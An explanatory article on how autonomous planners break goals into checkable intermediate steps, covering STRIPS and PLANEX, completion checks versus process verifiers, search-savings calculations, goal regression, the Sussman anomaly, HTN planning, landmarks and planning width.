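# Decomposing Goals into Checkable Intermediate Steps for Autonomous Planning

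## What is a checkable intermediate step?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that achieve a goal. When the goal is many actions away, a planner usually works through intermediate steps, or subgoals, which are conditions to bring about on the way to the final goal. A subgoal is checkable if a person, a sensor or a program can tell whether its condition holds. For example, a camera can show whether a cup is in the dishwasher, but no instrument can show whether two teams trust each other again.

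Checks let a system catch a failure before building on it, and they can greatly reduce the number of possibilities it has to search. But a check can confirm that a step is done without showing that the step brings the goal closer, and much of the difficulty in the subject comes from this.

### Means-ends analysis and STRIPS

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon made subgoals the core of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they described in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the current situation did not allow the operation, GPS set a new goal of making it possible. They gave the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce.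 The car needs a new battery, so the parent telephones a repair shop to bring one. Newell, Shaw and Simon called replacing a goal with easier goals a heuristic, a rule that often helps but doesn't guarantee success. They noted that no chess or checkers program of their day made essential use of this heuristic.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, applied the method to Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Their planner kept the search strategy of GPS but described the world in logical statements. Hendler, Tate and Drummond noted in *AI Planning* (1990) that the planner's notation for actions, published in 1971, became the field's common vocabulary.

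*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a small example. A robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms. These facts make up the state, a full description of what matters to the task at one moment. The goal is a condition on the state, namely that a box is in room 1. The robot has two actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

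| Action | Preconditions | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from room x to room y | Robot in x; the door connects x and y | Robot in x | Robot in y |
| Push a box through a door from room x to room y | Robot in x; box in x; the door connects x and y | Robot in x; box in x | Robot in y; box in y |

STRIPS starts from the goal of having a box in room 1. No box is there yet, so it searches for an action that would put one there and finds pushing the box from room 2 into room 1. That action requires the robot to be in room 2, so "robot in room 2" becomes a subgoal. The robot can achieve this immediately by going through the door. The finished plan is to go into room 2 and then push the box into room 1. The subgoal's completion criterion, the stated condition that decides whether the robot has achieved it, is that the robot is in room 2.

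The planner treats everything not mentioned in an action's description as unchanged by that action. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention so that the planner would not have to prove, after every move, that each untouched object is still in its place. But if the programmer forgets to list a side effect, the plan will not account for it.

This derivation does not involve looking at the rooms. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, the description used in planning, from the routine that moves the robot. The robot can make an observation, such as a camera image or a bumper signal, and compare it with what the plan predicted only when a routine runs. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, concluded that a robot must monitor whether its plan is succeeding if its software cannot fully model its surroundings. Work on language-model agents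 makes the same distinction. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, separate the environment state, which is what is actually true, from the working state, which is the agent's current picture of it. When observations leave several states possible, the agent has a belief state that covers all of them.

### Acting, looking and trying again

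A system that executes a plan with checks goes round a loop:

1. Pick a subgoal that the present state allows it to pursue.
2. Act.
3. Observe the result.
4. Compare the observation with the completion criterion.
5. Continue to the next subgoal if the criterion holds. Otherwise retry the step or make a new plan.

A version of this idea appeared in psychology before it appeared in robotics. Ritchie and colleagues relate the idea to the "test-operate-test-exit" cycle, which George Miller and colleagues proposed in 1960 to describe human behaviour.

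A program called PLANEX ran the loop on Shakey. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) wanted it to skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat failed steps, and call for a new plan when the old one could no longer work. For each point in the plan, PLANEX computed a "kernel", the set of facts that must be true there for the remaining actions to reach the goal. Before every action, it checked the kernels from the end of the plan backwards until it found a true one, so it could skip several steps if a lucky change had made them unnecessary.

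Fikes traced the method through a scenario on paper, in which the robot has to push three boxes together and its model of the world contains three errors. On the way to the first box, it bumps into a box it did not know about. It backs off, takes a picture, adds the obstacle to its model and sets out again. It then finds that the first box is not where the model had it. In the corrected model, that box is already beside the second one, so PLANEX drops the action of pushing them together. Next, the robot reaches a closed door that the model had as open. No kernel is true any longer, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room to fetch the last box. The robot then resumes the original plan at its final step.

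Current systems differ mainly in when they check a step and how long they keep trying after it fails. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, groups checks by whether they happen before, during or after a step. In *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), a multi-agent robot system, a verification agent can test a subgoal's preconditions before the robot moves and compares the outcome with the criterion afterwards. When a step fails, some surveyed systems retry up to a fixed limit, while others stop or hand the task to a person.

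A limit on retries makes sense because repeating a step fixes only some failures. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of robot tasks with hidden obstacles, distinguishes slips from traps. A missed grasp is a slip, and a second try usually fixes it. A lock that opens only counterclockwise is a trap for a robot that keeps turning the key clockwise. The completion check returns "not done" in both cases, so the robot also has to work out why the step failed.

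### A plan as a list of triples

To run the loop over a long task, a system has to record what it intends, what would count as success and how far it has got. Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *FEIJOA*, a language-model agent that directs mobile robots, store exactly this. Their plan is a list of triples, each with a subgoal, a description of what counts as completing it, and a status. For a robot that has to clear a table and load the cups into a dishwasher, such a list might read as follows:

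1. (cups found; the robot's map holds a position for every cup on the table; done)
2. (dishwasher ready; the door is down and the upper rack is out; done)
3. (first cup loaded; the cup stands upside down in the rack and the gripper is empty; in progress)
4. (other cups loaded; every cup on the map stands upside down in the rack; not started)
5. (table clear; no object remains on the table; not started)
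6. (dishwasher shut; the latch has engaged; not started)

The middle entry, the criterion, matters most. "Load the first cup" doesn't specify whether a cup lying on its side counts. *ScopeAct* (2026), a system for operating phone apps, includes the criterion in the instruction itself, as in "stop when the saved expense is displayed". The criterion refers to the screen because that is what the agent can see.

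A step's status is less reliable than it looks. In FEIJOA, the language model assigns the status using evidence from the harness, the ordinary program around the model that runs its tool calls and keeps its plan. For results that need a visual check, the harness turns the intended effect into a claim, such as "the cup is in the rack", and gives a second language model that claim with images from before and after the action. The second model returns success, failure or uncertain. The agent can still misread the evidence and mark an unfinished step as done, which is called a false completion. A status can also go out of date. Xie and colleagues found that agents seldom restored all the lost progress when later actions undid completed steps. If a robot knocks over the first cup while loading the last, its list will still mark the first cup as done unless it checks the earlier steps again.

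*OntoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robots, sorts conditions by whether they must hold at some time, at the end or always. The "some time" conditions become subgoals. An "always" condition such as "break no cup" does not belong in the list of steps, because the robot can violate it but never complete it.

### Completion check, process verifier, goal test

A completion check tests whether a subgoal's criterion holds now. A goal test does the same for the final goal. A process verifier tests whether a partial plan or solution can still be extended to one that reaches the goal.

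Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, define a process verifier for a program that writes a text piece by piece. Let A be the set of complete texts that meet the requirement, and s the part written so far. Then

V(s) = 1 if and only if there is a continuation s′ such that s followed by s′ belongs to A.

A small example shows the difference. Someone has weights of 5, 3 and 8 kilograms and must choose some that total exactly 11, deciding on each weight in turn without going back. They put the 5 on the scale. The completion check passes because the 5 is on the scale. The goal test fails, but it would fail on almost any unfinished selection, so the failure doesn't show that the choice was wrong. The process verifier rejects the choice because the possible totals with the 5 included are 5, 8, 13 and 16, none of which is 11.

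With three weights, anyone can list all the totals. With a long list, this becomes the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Adding up a finished selection is still easy. Botta and colleagues use the problem to prove that producing a valid answer can be hard even when checking one is easy. A perfect process verifier would remove the difficulty, because a program could use it to build the answer one safe choice at a time, so perfect process verification must be hard too. A system can therefore have quick completion checks and a quick goal test but no quick way to tell whether its current path can still reach the goal. If the chooser can take the 5 off again, the mistake only wastes time, so a process verifier is most useful where steps are irreversible or time is short.

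The kernels in PLANEX are one-sided process verifiers. A true kernel means that the rest of the current plan will reach the goal, provided the actions work as described. If no kernel is true, the current plan has failed, but another may exist, as the detour around the closed door showed. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, applies the idea to single subgoals. Its annotators record which subgoal a step serves and, separately, whether that subgoal is still achievable or is blocked, for example by a missing file.

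An agent may also lack a goal test. The FEIJOA agent has no program to check whether it has carried out the instruction, and uses its own judgement to decide when it is finished. In ScopeAct, completing a subgoal only moves the work to the next one, and a separate review decides whether the whole task is complete.

### Steps that succeed and do not help

STRIPS sometimes produced plans containing an action followed by its exact reverse, such as entering a room and immediately leaving it. Each step would pass its completion check, but together they left the state unchanged, so PLANEX dropped such pairs.

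Harmful steps are harder to catch. Ritchie and colleagues describe an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions to meet a budget. It cancels a cheap, barely used tool, which closes the budget gap but breaks an integration that another tool, one the company is keeping, depended on. The completion check correctly passes, since the subscription is gone. Checking the cancellation more carefully would not have helped, because the action's description listed the saving but left out the integration. An "always" condition that the retained tools keep working would have caught the problem, if someone had thought to write one.

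### Three tasks compared

Tasks differ in how many of their steps can be checked, who can check them, and how long the result takes to arrive. The dishwasher robot is at one end of the range. Next is a software agent that translates a program into a new programming language and has a test suite for the old version. At the other end is an agent that a company asks to restore trust between two teams after a quarrel. The times below are rough estimates for an ordinary case.

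| Task | Subgoal | Who or what can check it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | Door down, rack out | Camera | Seconds |
| | Each cup in the rack | Camera and gripper sensor | Seconds |
| | Table clear | Camera | Seconds |
| | Door shut | Latch sensor | Seconds |
| New language | Each module compiles | Compiler | Seconds to minutes |
| | Each module passes its tests | Test suite | Minutes |
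| | The whole program passes all tests | Test suite | Minutes to hours |
| | The program behaves as before where no test looks | Users and maintainers | Weeks, or never |
| Trust | Every member has had a private talk with the agent | The agent's own records | Same day |
| | Both teams accept one account of the quarrel | The members, if they answer candidly | Days |
| | The teams have held a joint meeting | Anyone present | Same day |
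| | Each team has kept its first promises | The other team | Weeks |
| | Members rely on each other unprompted | No agreed checker | Months, if at all |

For the dishwasher, the quick checks cover nearly everything the owner wants. For the program, they cover what the tests cover, and passing the tests is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for unchanged behaviour, which no one can measure directly. In the trust task, the same-day checks cover only events. The agent can confirm that everyone came to the joint meeting, but the meeting may have left the teams angrier than before.

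## How much search does a check on each step save?

A check on each step can make a search vastly shorter. Simon (1962) illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. There are 10^20 combinations, and someone trying them blindly would expect to go through about half, or 5 × 10^19. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 tries per dial and 500 in total.

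The British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) had already given the general rule. If a problem has n parts with m possible values each, there are m^n combinations, but someone who can settle each part separately has only m·n values to try. In his example, 1,000 parts with 100 values each have 10^2000 combinations, but settling the parts separately takes at most 100,000 tries, or a little over a day at one per second. Faster testing hardly helps at this scale, because a device that tests a million combinations every microsecond would still need 10^1988 seconds to try them all.

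The click saves so much because it depends on only one dial and stays valid. As Simon put it, a dial that has clicked "does not need to be touched again" while the thief sets the others. Clicks that covered more dials would save less. If the safe clicked only when both dials of a pair were right, each pair would take about 5,000 tries and the whole safe about 25,000. If each click covered five dials, the safe would take about ten billion tries.

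### Splitting a long search

Suppose a planner can choose from b actions at each step and the goal is d steps away. There are b^d action sequences of that length. If the planner knows k evenly spaced conditions that a solution meets along the way, with the goal itself as the last one, it can search for the first condition, stop when a check shows that the condition holds, and start a new search from there. Each search covers b^(d/k) sequences, so the total is about k·b^(d/k).

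With three choices per step and a goal 12 steps away, a search without subgoals covers 3^12 = 531,441 sequences. With a check after every third step, it covers 4 × 3^3 = 108. Other spacings give the following costs:

| Number of stretches | Steps in each | Sequences to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 531,441 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,458 |
| 3 | 4 | 243 |
| 4 | 3 | 108 |
| 6 | 2 | 54 |
| 12 | 1 | 36 |

The first check saves the most search. Placed halfway, it removes more than 99% of the sequences, while going from six stretches to twelve saves only 18. More frequent checks save more when each step offers more choices. With 100 choices per step, checking every step instead of every second step reduces the search from 60,000 sequences to 1,200.

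These figures leave out the search needed to find the subgoals. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) includes it by analyzing a planner that first searches for a rough plan with one step for each stretch, then fills in the stretches. If the rough search also has three choices per step, a four-step rough plan adds 3^4 = 81 sequences to the 108, for a total of 189. If four agents fill in the four stretches at the same time, the search takes only as long as 81 + 27 = 108 sequences would, although the total work stays the same.

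Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that rough plans at several levels of detail can save even more. If the number of levels grows with the length of the solution, each search can stay equally small, so the total work grows in proportion to the solution's length instead of exponentially. Montgomery and Durfee confirmed this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle meets every assumption of the analysis, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that don't. They also tested delivery robots that had to avoid collisions, a task that breaks many of the assumptions. Working at several levels still helped, but when they relaxed the assumptions further, the extra levels only added overhead.

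The formula k·b^(d/k) depends on four main assumptions:

1. A solution of the original length passes through all the subgoals. A subgoal off the route adds steps, and the search fails if no solution passes through it.
2. The stretches are about equal. Three stretches of one step and one of nine cost 19,692 sequences instead of 108.
3. The planner can work on each stretch separately. If two of the four stretches interfere and it has to solve them together, the cost rises to 783.
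4. Every way of reaching a subgoal leaves the next one within reach. Otherwise the planner may have to go back and reach the subgoal differently.

In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang studied planners for which the fourth assumption fails. In experiments with two planning programs, ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK, rough plans saved work only when the program could fill in most of them. Otherwise, planning was sometimes slower with rough plans than without them.

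Bacchus and Yang's mathematical model suggests why. A planner wastes the most work when it can fill in some of its rough plans but not nearly all of them, because a bad plan can then survive several levels of detail before it fails. If it can fill in nearly all of them, it rarely has to start again, and if it can fill in very few, most bad plans fail early. Bacchus and Yang found that planners with unreliable rough plans usually fall into the middle range.

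Still, subgoals can reduce search even when most of them are wrong. In the 12-step example, a planner might try 100 sets of subgoals before finding a good one. At 189 sequences per set, it would search 18,900 sequences, about a twenty-eighth as many as it would without subgoals.

### Checking a text at every symbol

Botta and colleagues proved how much search a process verifier can save in a simple model of writing. A generator, such as a language model, writes a text one symbol per call, choosing each symbol at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far. The task is to produce a text that meets some requirement and that the generator could have written. They measure search by the expected number of calls to the generator.

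Their first theorem concerns texts of D symbols, each 0 or 1, that must contain an even number of 1s. The generator contains a secret string of D − 1 symbols. It chooses each of the first D − 1 symbols of the text by tossing a fair coin, then adds a last symbol that makes the number of 1s even if they match the secret and odd if they don't. The generator can therefore produce only one valid text. A program may have the generator continue any string, but a wrong guess reveals only that the secret is some other string.

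Botta and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^(D−1) expected calls for any method on a text of D symbols, which is 524,288 calls when D is 20. But 2^(D−1) is the number of possible secrets, and a program that tries them in random order would find the right one about halfway through on average, so the stated bound is too high by about a factor of two. The expected number of calls still doubles with every added symbol.

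A process verifier that checks only the requirement would not help here, because any unfinished text can still end up with an even number of 1s and the verifier would accept them all. A verifier that also accounted for what the generator can write could reject the first symbol that departs from the secret, which would reduce the expected number of calls for 20 symbols to 39. A robot's planner has the same problem if it checks whether the goal is still possible in principle but ignores what the robot can do.

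Another of their results compares checking at the end with checking along the way. The only acceptable text is now a string of D zeros, and the generator produces each symbol by a fair coin toss.

- **Check at the end.** Each attempt takes D calls and succeeds with probability 1/2^D. The program needs 2^D attempts on average, so the expected cost is D·2^D calls.
- **Check every symbol.** A perfect process verifier rejects a 1 immediately, and the program draws again. A fair coin takes two tosses on average to give a zero, so the expected cost is 2D calls.

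For 20 symbols, checking only at the end takes 20,971,520 calls, while checking after every symbol takes 40. Checking after every five symbols would take 640, because each of the four blocks needs 32 attempts of five calls. The task is artificial, since anyone who knows the requirement could write the zeros, but it isolates the effect of checking earlier.

The method finds an acceptable text, but it doesn't produce all acceptable texts with equal probability. Suppose a text of three symbols, each 0 or 1, must contain at least one 0. Seven texts qualify, but the program produces 110 a quarter of the time, because any text that starts with 11 must end in 0.

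The saving also depends on how often the generator goes wrong, and it is much smaller when the generator is good. If each symbol is right with probability q, generating D correct symbols takes an expected D/q^D calls with a single check at the end and D/q calls with a check on every symbol. For 20 symbols and q = 0.95, these are about 56 and 21 calls.

This helps to explain why Botta and colleagues measured far smaller gains with trained models. They trained a small language model to write correctly nested brackets and a very simple second network to detect its mistakes. When the second network flagged a mistake, the program erased the last few symbols and wrote them again. On 10,000 unfamiliar beginnings, this reduced errors from about 462 to 200. When the program also excluded the least likely symbols, a common precaution, erasing and rewriting reduced errors from 240 to 179.

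How far the program went back made a large difference. From points where the model tended to go wrong, it completed only 33% of texts correctly. Erasing one symbol before continuing raised this to 37%, and erasing eight raised it to 79%. A check on the latest symbol can thus detect an error too late for erasing that symbol alone to fix it.

In another experiment, CodeLlama, a language model for programming, wrote test cases for a simple Python function. The share of test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66% to 71% with a trained verifier, while a verifier that gave random scores left it at 66%. The standard error of the original figure was about four percentage points over five runs, so the improvement could be due to chance.

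### The cost of a perfect process verifier

It is trivial to tell whether an unfinished text can still become a row of zeros, but for the knapsack problem the same kind of check can be as hard as solving the whole problem. The knapsack problem is to choose weights that add up to an exact total. Botta and colleagues represent the choice as a text of 0s and 1s, where a 1 means taking the weight in that position and a 0 means leaving it. The generator tosses a fair coin for every symbol, so it contains no secret. The program has all the information from the start and only the computing is difficult, whereas in the theorem about the secret string it lacked information that no amount of computing could replace.

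With a perfect process verifier, a program could decide which of 40 weights to take by asking 80 questions instead of searching about a trillion possible selections. It would ask two questions per weight, one about taking it and one about leaving it. But the count of 80 leaves out the work of answering each question, and the answers for the first weight alone settle whether the problem has a solution.

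If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a program can list in advance every total the remaining weights can produce. In the earlier example with weights of 5, 3 and 8 kilograms and a target of 11, the list for the last two weights is 0, 3, 8 and 11. Taking the 5 would leave 6 kilograms, which is not on the list. Such lists work as a perfect process verifier, but making them amounts to solving the problem in advance. For 40 weights and a target of 10,000, they need at most about 400,000 entries. If the weights have 30 digits, a single list can contain hundreds of billions of totals.

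A perfect verifier needs much less computation for nested brackets. If the finished text must have a fixed, even length, an unfinished text can still be completed correctly as long as every closing bracket matches the latest open one and enough room remains to close the rest. A program can track both conditions as it reads. Whether perfect process verification is practical therefore depends on the structure of the task.

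Where no such rule exists, developers can train a process verifier on examples, as Botta and colleagues did. This makes sense if the verifier will be used on many problems, since it has to be trained only once. But a trained verifier makes mistakes, and a fair comparison has to include the resources used to produce it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a theoretical study of search with faulty verifiers, leaves open the question of when standard training methods can produce verifiers that meet its assumptions.

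### Saving search and saving rework

A click on Simon's safe shows that the current dial setting belongs to the combination, whereas a camera image of a cup in a dishwasher rack shows only where the cup is. Suppose a robot has to load a row of eight slots with six cups, which take one slot each, and then a bowl that needs two neighbouring slots. If it places the cups at random, every cup passes its completion check, but the two free slots are next to each other only one time in four. The six checks therefore do not narrow the search for an arrangement that works.

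A process verifier for this task would check after each cup is placed whether two neighbouring slots are still free, which it could do from the same camera image. If every item had its own marked slot, the completion check alone would be enough, because a cup in its slot would never need to move.

A check cuts the search exponentially if it catches wrong choices soon after the planner makes them and the planner never has to reconsider a choice that passes. Perfect process verifiers do this whether or not the choices can be reversed. Completion checks do it only when every way of achieving the subgoal leaves the goal reachable. A goal test doesn't do it, because it runs only after the planner has made all its choices.

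If the planner already has a correct plan, a completion check saves no search. It only catches errors in carrying out the plan, though this can still save a lot of work. Simon's example is a pair of watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. The telephone interrupts them once in every hundred parts they add. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable groups of ten parts and then combines them in tens, so he loses only the group he is working on when he is interrupted.

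Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Under the same assumptions, a full count of the parts each man adds per finished watch gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora, a factor of about 2,000. Neither man is searching, since both know where every part goes. Simon noted this difference from the safe example, and warned that the safe example may exaggerate the benefit because it treats all combinations as equally likely.

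A completion check can give a robot a similar advantage if it catches a failed step before later steps depend on it. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each step fails one time in ten, and an unnoticed failure ruins the whole run. If the robot checks only at the end, it performs about 165 steps on average to succeed. If it can check each step and repeat those that fail, it performs about 22. This saving also grows exponentially with the length of the plan, but the growth rate depends on the robot's reliability. At a failure rate of 1%, each additional step multiplies the expected number of complete runs by about 1.01, compared with a factor of 3 for the number of sequences in a blind search with three choices per step.

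## How does a planner find the steps and put them in order?

A planner can find intermediate steps by working backwards from the goal, as STRIPS did in the example of the box and two rooms. Planning researchers call this goal regression. Pollock (1998), in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, breaks it down into three operations:

1. If the goal already holds, propose a plan with no steps.
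2. If it doesn't, find an action that would achieve it and make that action's preconditions the new goal.
3. If a goal has several parts, plan for each part separately and merge the plans.

Merging causes most of the difficulty, because plans that work separately can spoil each other.

### Loading a dishwasher, backwards

Suppose a cup is on the table, the dishwasher is shut with its rack in, and the robot's gripper is empty. The goal is to have the cup in the rack and the dishwasher shut. The robot has six actions:

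| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Door shut; gripper empty | Door down |
| Pull out the rack | Door down; rack in; gripper empty | Rack out |
| Pick up the cup | Cup on table; gripper empty | Robot holds cup |
| Put the cup in the rack | Robot holds cup; rack out | Cup in rack; gripper empty |
| Push in the rack | Rack out; gripper empty | Rack in |
| Close the door | Door down; rack in; gripper empty | Door shut |

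The dishwasher is already shut, so that part of the goal needs no steps. Only one action puts the cup in the rack, and it requires the rack to be out and the robot to be holding the cup. These two conditions become subgoals. The robot can pick up the cup immediately. Pulling the rack out requires the door to be down, so "door down" becomes another subgoal. The robot can open the door immediately, so the regression stops there.

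The merged plan has four actions, which interfere in two ways. First, if the robot picks up the cup before opening the door, it has no free gripper for the door. The planner can fix this by having the robot open the door and pull out the rack before it picks up the cup. Second, opening the door undoes "door shut", a part of the goal that was already true. Reordering can't fix this, because the cup can't go in while the door is shut, so the planner has to make "door shut" a subgoal again once the cup is in. The rack must be in before the door can close, so regression adds two more actions, for a total of six.

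Many planners detect such conflicts with causal links. A causal link records which step produces a condition and which later step needs it. For example, pulling out the rack produces the condition "rack out", which the step of placing the cup needs. Any step that could make the condition false between those two steps is a threat, and the planner must move it or restore the condition. During execution, if a completion check shows that the rack is still in, the link shows which later step this will block.

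If two steps don't have to happen in a particular order, the planner can leave them unordered. Pollock gives two reasons for doing so. A planner that picks an arbitrary order may have to revise it when it adds more steps, and an agent may learn only during execution which order is more efficient.

Pollock also doubts that an agent in a complicated environment can always work out every threat in advance. In that case, it can't wait for proof that two plans are compatible before merging them. He proposes that it merge them provisionally and withdraw the merged plan if it discovers a conflict.

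### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known case of interference comes from the research for Sussman's thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

A planner that completes one subgoal before turning to the next, and returns to any that it has undone, does badly in either order:

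- **A on B first.** The robot moves C to the table and A onto B. To put B on C, it then has to take A off again. The whole job takes five moves.
- **B on C first.** The robot moves B onto C in one move, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of the pile. Getting it out undoes the first subgoal, and the whole job takes seven moves.

The best plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves serve the subgoal "A on B", and the middle one serves "B on C", so a planner can find this plan only if it interleaves steps for the two subgoals.

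If the planner immediately moves B onto C, that step passes its completion check because B is on C. But the move increases the distance to the goal from three moves to four.

Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if the planner can achieve them in some order without having to undo any it has already achieved. The subgoals "A on B" and "B on C" are not serializable. Korf pointed out that this is due to the choice of subgoals. If the planner also has the subgoal "C on the table" and achieves it first, it can then put B on C and A on B without undoing anything.

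Whether subgoals interfere also depends on the planner. The lecture slides *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* call two subgoals trivially serializable for a type of plan if every plan of that type for one subgoal can be extended into a plan for both. A planner that only adds actions at the end can't extend "move B onto C" into a plan for both subgoals without undoing that move. A planner that can insert actions anywhere can put "move C to the table" before it and "move A onto B" after it. More flexible plans take more computation to process, so the slides recommend the least flexible type that still handles most of the problems.

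Some puzzles have no convenient serializable subgoals. In Rubik's Cube, the natural subgoals are to put the small cubes in place one by one, but every published method that Korf knew of had to disturb some of them again. He tested four measures of progress on the 2 × 2 × 2 version, which has 3,674,160 states, by computing every state's true distance from the solution. The average distance was 8.76 moves. For almost every score on all four measures, the average distance of the states with that score was within 10% of this figure. States that scored as nearly solved were, on average, slightly further from the solution than states overall.

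Korf noted that "get one move closer to the solution" is always a serializable subgoal. But the only known ways to check it for Rubik's Cube were an exhaustive search or a table of all the states. His own method used macros, which are fixed sequences of moves that disturb earlier subgoals and restore them by the end. With n subgoals, its solutions are at most n times as long as the shortest one.

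### Steps written by hand

The most direct way to get good subgoals is for an expert to write them down. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the expert supplies methods for breaking a large task into smaller ones, and the planner applies them until only actions the robot can perform remain. For clearing a table, one method might be "if a cup is on the table, load it, then clear the table", and another "if no cup is left, shut the dishwasher". Because the expert puts shutting the dishwasher last, the planner never has to detect that opening the door conflicts with the goal.

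An HTN planner's plan always follows the expert's methods, and the robot can carry it out if the action descriptions are correct. But the methods may not cover every situation. If no one has written a method for a full rack, the planner may find no plan even though the robot could wash the last cup by hand. A plan can also follow the methods and still not do what the owner wants, because the planner assumes that completing the small tasks completes the large one.

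HTN planning can also take a lot of computation. A method may contain the same task it breaks down, as "clear the table" does above, and several tasks may be in progress at the same time. Without restrictions, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether the methods lead to a plan. Restricting recursion or the order of tasks can make it decidable, though some restricted versions are still very hard.

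### Landmarks

A program can also look for landmarks. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. In the dishwasher example, "door down", "rack out" and "robot holds cup" are landmarks.

Finding all the landmarks is as hard in the worst case as planning itself, because the program has to rule out every plan that avoids a given fact. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use a faster method that misses some landmarks. It works backward from the goal. For each landmark, it looks at the actions that could first achieve it, and any precondition they all share becomes a candidate landmark. This can miss a landmark when there are alternative actions. For example, if either of two planes can deliver a package, one action requires the package to be in plane 1 and the other requires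 it to be in plane 2, so they share no precondition. Looking one step further back solves this case, because the package must be at the departure airport before either plane can take it.

The program also orders the landmarks. A necessary order means that one fact must hold immediately before another can become true. A reasonable order means that achieving the facts in the reverse order would force the planner to undo one and achieve it again. For Sussman's blocks, the program uses these rules to put "nothing on A" before "B on C", and "B on C" before "A on B", which is the order that leads to the three-move plan.

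Hoffmann and colleagues use the ordered landmarks in a control loop around an ordinary planner. In each round, the planner's goal is to achieve any one of the landmarks that have no unachieved predecessors. The loop then removes the achieved landmarks from the list and repeats. When no landmarks remain, the planner is given the complete goal. In tests on eight kinds of problem, this consistently made two versions of a planner called FF faster, sometimes dramatically. It made another planner, LPG, faster on about half of the kinds of problem. The plans were usually slightly longer.

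Speed is the main benefit, because a landmark guarantees little about progress. Every successful plan passes through it, but many failed ones may too, and the loop doesn't check whether achieving one landmark ruins another. *The LAMA Planner*, a later paper on landmark-based planning, notes that goals achieved early may no longer hold when the loop ends, and that some of the computed orders may be wrong. The method also assumes that each landmark needs to be achieved only once. This is false for the dishwasher, whose door is shut at the start and has to be shut again at the end, but the final request for the complete goal makes the planner shut it again.

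### Sketches and width

*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) introduced width, a measure that limits how much search it takes to get from one subgoal to the next. HTN methods and landmarks don't set such a limit. Width depends on how many facts a search has to track together, and a subgoal can be many actions away and still have a small width.

The search procedure IW(k) explores states in order of their distance from the start. It keeps a state only if it makes some combination of at most k facts true for the first time in the search. If a problem has N possible facts, IW(k) expands at most N^k states, however many states the problem has. With b possible actions per state, its running time grows at most in proportion to b·N^(2k−1).

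*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) defines a problem's width using collections of fact sets. One set in the collection must be true at the start. Any shortest plan for making a set true must either solve the problem or need just one more action to be a shortest plan for making another set in the collection true. The width is the smallest k for which such a collection exists with at most k facts in each set. If the width is at most k, the search algorithm IW(k) finds a shortest plan for the problem.

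To clear a block with 50 others piled on it, a robot picks up the top block, puts it on the table, picks up the next, and so on for 99 actions. A single fact, such as "the robot holds block 7", identifies each stage, so the width is 1. With 51 blocks there are 2,704 possible facts, so IW(1) expands at most 2,704 states, although there are more than 10^66 ways to arrange the blocks. Putting one given block on another has width 2. Building arbitrary towers has no fixed width unless P = NP, because finding the shortest plans for them is NP-hard.

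A task with many parts can be too wide to search as a whole but easy to search in pieces. In Bonet and Geffner's example, a robot carries packages one at a time to a target. Delivering one package has width 2, but the width of delivering them all grows without limit as the number of packages increases, because the search would have to keep track of every package already at the target.

A policy sketch specifies how to divide such a task into subgoals. Bonet and Geffner introduced sketches in *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) as sets of rules about features of the state. People can write these rules by hand, or programs can learn them. For the delivery robot, one rule is enough: if undelivered packages remain, reach a state with fewer of them. Each subgoal is to deliver one package, and IW(2) can find a plan for that.

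Sketches have a stronger guarantee than the other methods. *On Policy Reuse* (2024) states that a sketch solves every problem in a class in polynomial time if its rules can't go on producing subgoals forever and every subgoal the robot may face has a width below a fixed limit. The planner then never has to backtrack past a completed subgoal. However, the plans may be longer than necessary, and someone has to find suitable features and prove that both conditions hold.

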